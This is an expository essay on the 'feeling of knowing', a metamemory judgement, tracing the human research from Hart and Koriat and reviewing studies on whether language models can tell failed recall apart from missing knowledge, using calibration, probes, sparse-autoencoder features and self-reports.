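Someone who cannot recall a name can often tell whether they would recognise it, a judgement psychologists call a *feeling of knowing*. This seems to be a quicker way to check for stored knowledge than relearning the answer. A language model with a reliable equivalent could report which of its wrong answers came from failed recall and which from missing knowledge. Models have internal signals that predict whether an answer will be right, but so far neither these signals nor the models' own reports have reliably separated the two kinds of failure.

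### Hart's three steps

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the standard method:

1. People try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system.
2. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the answer.
3. They take a multiple-choice test on the questions they missed.

The predictions were fairly accurate in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Dozens of later studies used the same method. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the usual result as reliably better than chance but far from perfect.

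Part of the inaccuracy comes from the multiple-choice test, which people can pass by guessing or by ruling out the other options. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried two tests without options, and found that the feeling of knowing predicts more than the ability to rule out wrong answers. In one test, they flashed the correct answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds, then for slightly longer each time until the person could read it. People needed somewhat fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew. In the other, people studied the missed answers again, and their earlier feelings predicted which ones they would relearn.

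Calderon and colleagues see a parallel in their own results, where models could often pick out answers to reverse questions that they could not produce. But those results cover only Hart's first and third steps. The feeling of knowing is the second step, a prediction that the models did not have to make in the multiple-choice test.

### Three explanations of the feeling

Hart believed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory. Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, compares this monitor to a computer directory, which lists the files on a disk so the computer can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It might explain why people can reply at once that they have no idea when asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents (an example from Koriat,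 1995).

Gershman and colleagues point out that most models of memory can detect an item only by retrieving at least part of it. A key-value memory could instead look for a matching address without retrieving the contents. They cite evidence that people take less time to say whether they can answer a trivia question than to answer it. That evidence fits a direct check of addresses, but a quick judgement could also rest on how familiar the question seems.

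The second explanation, which Reder and Ritter supported in 1992, attributes the feeling of knowing to familiarity. Koriat recounts experiments in which showing people the words of a question beforehand strengthened their feeling of knowing the answer, but showing them the answer beforehand did not. If the feeling came from a monitor that detected stored answers, the results should have been the opposite.

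Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed the third explanation, that the feeling of knowing reflects how much comes to mind, and how easily, when people try to retrieve an answer, whether or not what comes to mind is right. Koriat once spent a day trying to remember who had written a book on thinking, feeling quite sure that the name contained a W and an N, and less sure of an S. When a friend suggested Wason, Koriat realised that the letters had probably come from that name, but that Wason was not the author. Koriat later remembered the right name, McKellar, which contains none of those letters. Koriat had been right to feel strongly that he knew the name, but the feeling may have come from information about the wrong person.

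The explanations differ most when familiarity doesn't match what is stored. For example, someone may have read a lot about Oasis but never learned where the band first played. Or they may have learned it, but the question describes the band in an unfamiliar way.

| Explanation | Familiar question, answer not stored | Unfamiliar question, answer stored |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the stored item | Weak feeling | Strong feeling |
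| Familiarity of the question | Strong feeling | Weak feeling |
| Amount of partial information | Strong if related details come to mind, even wrong ones | Strong only if something comes to mind |

*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) tested these predictions by sorting questions by how many people answered them and how many of those answers were right. Questions that prompted more answers produced a stronger feeling of knowing, whether or not people could later recognise the right answer. The feeling predicted recognition when most of the answers were right, but when most were wrong, it either did not predict recognition or was stronger when recognition was less likely. A monitor with direct access to memory should not be misled in this way. Koriat argues that the feeling is usually accurate only because what comes to mind is usually right.

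Researchers disagree about whether wrong information strengthens the feeling of knowing as much as right information does. Norman and colleagues found that correct partial knowledge was associated with better recognition later. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, combine the second and third explanations. In their account, familiarity acts first, and partial information matters only if the question is familiar enough to make the person search for an answer.

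### Two predictions that are easy to confuse

Hart asked people for a feeling of knowing only after they had failed to answer. Most research on language models instead tries to predict whether the model's answer will be right. A signal can work very well for one of these tasks and be useless for the other.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that 300 of its errors are recall failures and 100 are due to ignorance. A signal that is high for every correct answer and equally low for every error would predict correctness perfectly, but it could not distinguish the recall failures from the errors due to ignorance.

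Now take a signal that perfectly detects storage. It is high for the 600 right answers and the 300 recall failures, and low only for the 100 absent facts. Suppose we use it to predict correctness by comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one. In a quarter of the comparisons, the wrong answer concerns an absent fact and the signal ranks the pair correctly. In the rest it gives a tie, which counts as half. The chance of ranking the pair correctly is therefore

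$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the usual standard, this ideal detector of stored knowledge would look like a poor measure of what the model knows.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question, given only the question. The estimates worked well on questions like those used in training. They partly generalized to other kinds of questions but were less well calibrated there.

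Newer models also have such signals without special training. Sok and colleagues measured 16 open models' uncertainty about the first token of an answer, meaning how widely each model spread its probability over the possible tokens. This uncertainty predicted whether the answer would be right, with a ranking score of about 0.6 to 0.85. In Llama-3.1 8B, it did nearly as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer, and much better than uncertainty at the second or third token. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes any of its answer.

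Asking a model directly whether it knows an answer gives a weaker result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models a trivia question in one conversation and whether they knew the answer in a separate one. The next table shows the results for three proprietary models from late 2025, all of which now have successors. The middle columns are calculated from the published figures.

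| Model | Questions answered correctly | "Yes, I know" when right | "Yes, I know" when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The measure in the last column comes from signal detection theory and corrects for a model's general readiness to answer "yes":

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{"yes" rate when right}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{"yes" rate when wrong})$$

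Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance, and Park and colleagues treat about 1 as moderate. The correction matters because a model that answers 93% of questions correctly would be right about itself 93% of the time if it simply claimed to know every answer. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its performance on 91% of questions, the highest rate of the three models, yet it had the lowest $d'$.

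The models were also often wrong when they said they did not know an answer. Of the questions each model said it did not know, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82% right in the other conversation and GPT-5.2 got 54% right.

This scoring counts "yes" followed by a wrong answer as an error. Hart's procedure would count the same "yes" as correct if the model could later recognise the answer. Some of GPT-5.2's "yes" replies to questions it got wrong may therefore have been accurate feelings of knowing, but the experiment cannot show how many.

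### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source of such judgements inside models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many simpler features. Some features responded to the names of people, films and other entities that the model could recall facts about, and others responded to the names of those it could not. By changing the strength of these features, the researchers could make a model invent details about an unknown entity or decline questions about a known one.

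Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one group of features pushes the model towards declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress that group. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous one that he did not write. They attribute the error to Karpathy's name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

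Reder and Ritter's explanation predicts this error for a familiar question with no accessible answer. The error also fits Koriat's explanation, since the name probably led the model to retrieve much related information, including the famous paper. It fits direct access least well, because a monitor that checked for the specific answer should have left the refusal in place, unless the model had stored a paper and could not recall it.

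A feature that responds to a name is also too coarse to separate the two kinds of failure. A model may have stored where Oasis played its first gig but never learned who designed the band's first record sleeve, and "Oasis" is equally familiar in both questions. If the question is reversed to ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the club's name may be obscure enough to trigger a refusal, even if the model has stored the fact and can recall it from the band's name.

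### Training models to report what they know

Park and colleagues also trained five open models to judge their own knowledge. They made many copies of each model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. For each question, a copy got one point for answering correctly and another if its claim to know or not know the answer matched whether it had answered correctly.

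The training raised $d'$ from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. A model with 3 billion parameters then scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on this measure, though it answered only 51% of the questions correctly. The improvement also appeared in a prompt format not used in training, which let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

Park and colleagues used questions about invented events to check that the models were not just judging how familiar a question seemed. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model half of the question–answer pairs, which raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%, and then gave it the self-judgement training on ordinary trivia. Its $d'$ on the invented questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

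This may not rule out familiarity, though they argue that it does because the model could not have seen these events in pretraining. The model saw half of the questions while learning the answers, and an accuracy of about one half suggests that it mostly got those questions right and the others wrong. If so, it could judge quite accurately whether it knew an answer just by recognizing the question, which is the cue the experiment was meant to exclude. A better control would show the model every question equally often and teach it the right answer to only half of them.

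Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's self-judgement keeps up when it learns new facts, as it should if the judgement drew directly on the model's memory. They trained seven models on trivia answers and measured how well the probability of "yes" to "Can you answer this question correctly?" separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the score for this separation fell in six. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 0.739 to 0.519, which is almost chance.

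In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way judged almost every question answerable, including questions it got wrong. Training only on answers may have biased it towards "yes", so the drop in score does not prove that it lost all information about its own knowledge. Training the models to make the judgement restored the score in all seven.

Repeated updates gave a clearer result. Fu and colleagues taught one model three batches of facts in turn. When they trained the judgement only after the first batch, its score on unseen questions fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third. When they retrained it after every batch, its score stayed at about 0.80. The judgement trained once still worked fairly well, so it must have learned something that applied to the changed model. Its decline suggests that it also depended on patterns specific to the model's earlier knowledge.

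The judgement also changes as a model writes. Fu and colleagues had a model solve maths problems and asked it at successive points whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew longer, the probability of "yes" moved towards 0 or 1. This only partly resembles Koriat's account, because judgements of "no" became more certain too. The study compared these judgements with the model's final judgement rather than with whether the solution was right, so it does not show that they became more accurate.

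Neither study trained or tested a model on distinguishing recall failures from ignorance. Both scoring methods penalise a model for claiming to know a fact when it answers wrongly, even if it has stored the fact, so they teach it to treat the two kinds of failure alike.

### Reports of a word on the tip of the tongue

Xia and colleagues did compare the two kinds of failure, using words that models had recognised but failed to name and words they had neither named nor recognised. They gave each model the definition again and asked it to name the word, reply "TOT" if it felt it knew the word but could not retrieve it, or reply "DK" if it did not know the word.

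If the reports tracked stored words, a model should reply "TOT" more often for recognised words than for unrecognised ones. Xia and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio. If a model replies "TOT" for a share $a$ of the recognised words and a share $b$ of the unrecognised ones, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

and a value of 1 means that the reports do not distinguish the two groups at all.

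When the researchers asked straight after telling the model its answer was wrong, the combined odds ratio for four models in English and Chinese was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. Even an odds ratio of 1.50 would be a weak effect, since a model that replied "TOT" for 50% of unrecognised words would do so for only 60% of recognised ones.

They also asked in a new conversation, using 14 models in both languages. The combined odds ratio was 0.90 (interval 0.74 to 1.09) in the 16 combinations of model and language where reports were neither very rare nor nearly universal. None of the 28 combinations showed a reliable effect in the expected direction, and two showed a reliable effect in the opposite direction. This result is less informative because, in a new conversation, a model may be thinking of a different word from the one the researchers mean.

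How often a model reported a tip-of-the-tongue state depended mostly on the model and how the researchers asked. In English, Gemma 3 27B replied "TOT" 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, although the number of recognised failures varied only about fourfold across the 14 models. The largest Llama model replied "TOT" to 10 of 1,503 definitions in new conversations, but did so for 78% of its recognised failures after the researchers had rejected its answer.

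Koriat raised a related problem with Hart's method, which asks for a feeling of knowing only after a wrong answer and so reveals the error. Someone who names Liechtenstein as the tiny principality between France and Spain is asked for a feeling of knowing, while someone who correctly names Andorra just gets the next question. The models' answers were rejected deliberately, but "TOT" may have become a natural reply to being corrected rather than a report about memory.

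A model's report about its own knowledge can diverge widely from other evidence. In the study's clearest recall failure, the largest Qwen model gave a wrong answer and then replied that it did not know the word, although it could produce "unilateralism" once it had the first letter.

The overall result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears, because recognition is a poor guide to storage here. Suppose that a model replied "TOT" for exactly the words that the first letter would bring out, which were 62.8% of the recognised English words and 49.1% of the unrecognised ones. Its odds ratio would be

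$$\frac{0.628/0.372}{0.491/0.509} \approx 1.75$$

and the Chinese figures give almost the same value. The upper limit of 1.50 excludes such perfect reports, but only narrowly, and it leaves room for reports that track stored words imperfectly. Comparing each report with the result of the first-letter test for the same word would be more direct.

### Signals that the models do not report

Xia and colleagues also compared several signals computed from the models with the models' own ratings. The next table's first score column shows how well each signal separated words a model failed to name from words it could name. The second shows how well it separated recognised failures from unrecognised ones. The ranges cover four models in two languages, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

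| Signal | Failure or success | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Probability that its own answer is correct, or P(True) | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Probe of internal states before the answer | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Model's rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |

Before trying to name the word, each model rated how confident it was that it could pick it out of four options. This rating was the closest match to Hart's question. The figures come from a version with an instruction to use the whole scale, but each model still used only 3 to 19 different numbers.

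Xia and colleagues got better results when they asked the same question in a "yes" or "no" form and read the probability of "yes", which predicted failure with a score of 0.52 to 0.70. This was also the only signal that showed some sign of separating the two kinds of failure, though only in English, where it was reliably different from chance in three cases. This modest effect is the closest these results come to a feeling of knowing, and it suggests that a model's probabilities can contain information that is missing from its written ratings.

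When the researchers chose which of the model's layers to probe using separate data from the data they scored, only one of the eight results separated the kinds of failure reliably better than chance, and with eight tests that could easily be luck. The probe had first scored up to 0.71, but they had then chosen the best of the model's many layers using the same data on which they reported the score, which can easily produce an apparent effect by accident.

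Xia and colleagues consider the question unsettled for English words because each of the four models had only 18 to 41 unrecognised failures, too few to detect a moderate effect. The Chinese data had more, 75 to 137 per model, but gave no better result. The experiments also covered only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so newer and larger ones might do better.

People seem to do somewhat better on this task. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, had 168 students rank the questions they had missed by how strongly they felt they knew the answers. Each student then took one of four tests: relearning, reading flashed answers, or choosing among four or eight options. The average correlation between feeling and performance was 0.28. The type of correlation they used, called gamma, converts easily to a ranking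 score:

$$V = \frac{1 + G}{2}$$

A gamma of 0.28 gives a $V$ of 0.64, which means that when two missed questions had different results on the later test, the one with the stronger feeling of knowing had the better result 64% of the time. The models' ratings scored 0.48 to 0.56 on a similar task, but the materials and tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is difficult

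A signal can predict failure well without involving self-knowledge. Rare words are hard for most models, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that a definition describes something obscure. Xia and colleagues therefore predicted failures from four simple features of each word, such as its frequency and length, without looking inside the model. This scored 0.60 to 0.61 in English, within the probes' range, and 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese, where it beat every probe. Predicting a model's failures from the other five models' failure rate on the same word scored 0.86 to 0.93.

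A claim of self-knowledge implies that the model has information about its own memory that an outsider lacks. These comparisons undermine that claim, since an outsider with a word list, or with five other models, could predict the failures as well or better. The probe's success therefore does not show that the model has detected anything about its own memory. The probe may still be useful in practice because it needs only one pass through one model.

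Students' feelings of knowing also failed this test. Nelson and colleagues compared each student's own ranking with two rankings based on earlier groups of people.

| Basis of the ranking | Average gamma | Chance of ordering a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

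A question's difficulty predicted a student's results better than the student's own feeling did, mainly on the two multiple-choice tests. Inconsistent judgements did not seem to be the reason. When students compared some pairs of questions a second time, they made the same choice 83% of the time, and most reversals involved questions they had ranked about equally.

Yet the students' own feelings were more accurate than other people's, so those feelings did contain personal information. A signal can therefore contain self-knowledge even if it predicts less accurately than a measure of difficulty. A better test is whether the signal improves a prediction that already accounts for difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues came close to this test when they found that probes of a model's own states had a small advantage on questions where two models differed. This is some evidence that models carry information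 about their own recall, but it concerns whether an answer will be right, not why it is wrong.

To test the second task properly, researchers need errors whose cause they know. They could teach a model some invented facts, check that it recalls them, and then make them inaccessible by training it on other people's biographies, as Palit and colleagues did. For comparison, the model would also read names it never saw linked, as in Zhou's control facts, so that both sets of questions were equally familiar. If the model claimed to know the inaccessible facts more often than facts it never learned, familiarity could not explain the difference. Researchers could also reward the model for telling the two apart. Testing it on new facts would then show whether a model can learn the judgement that Hart asked of people.
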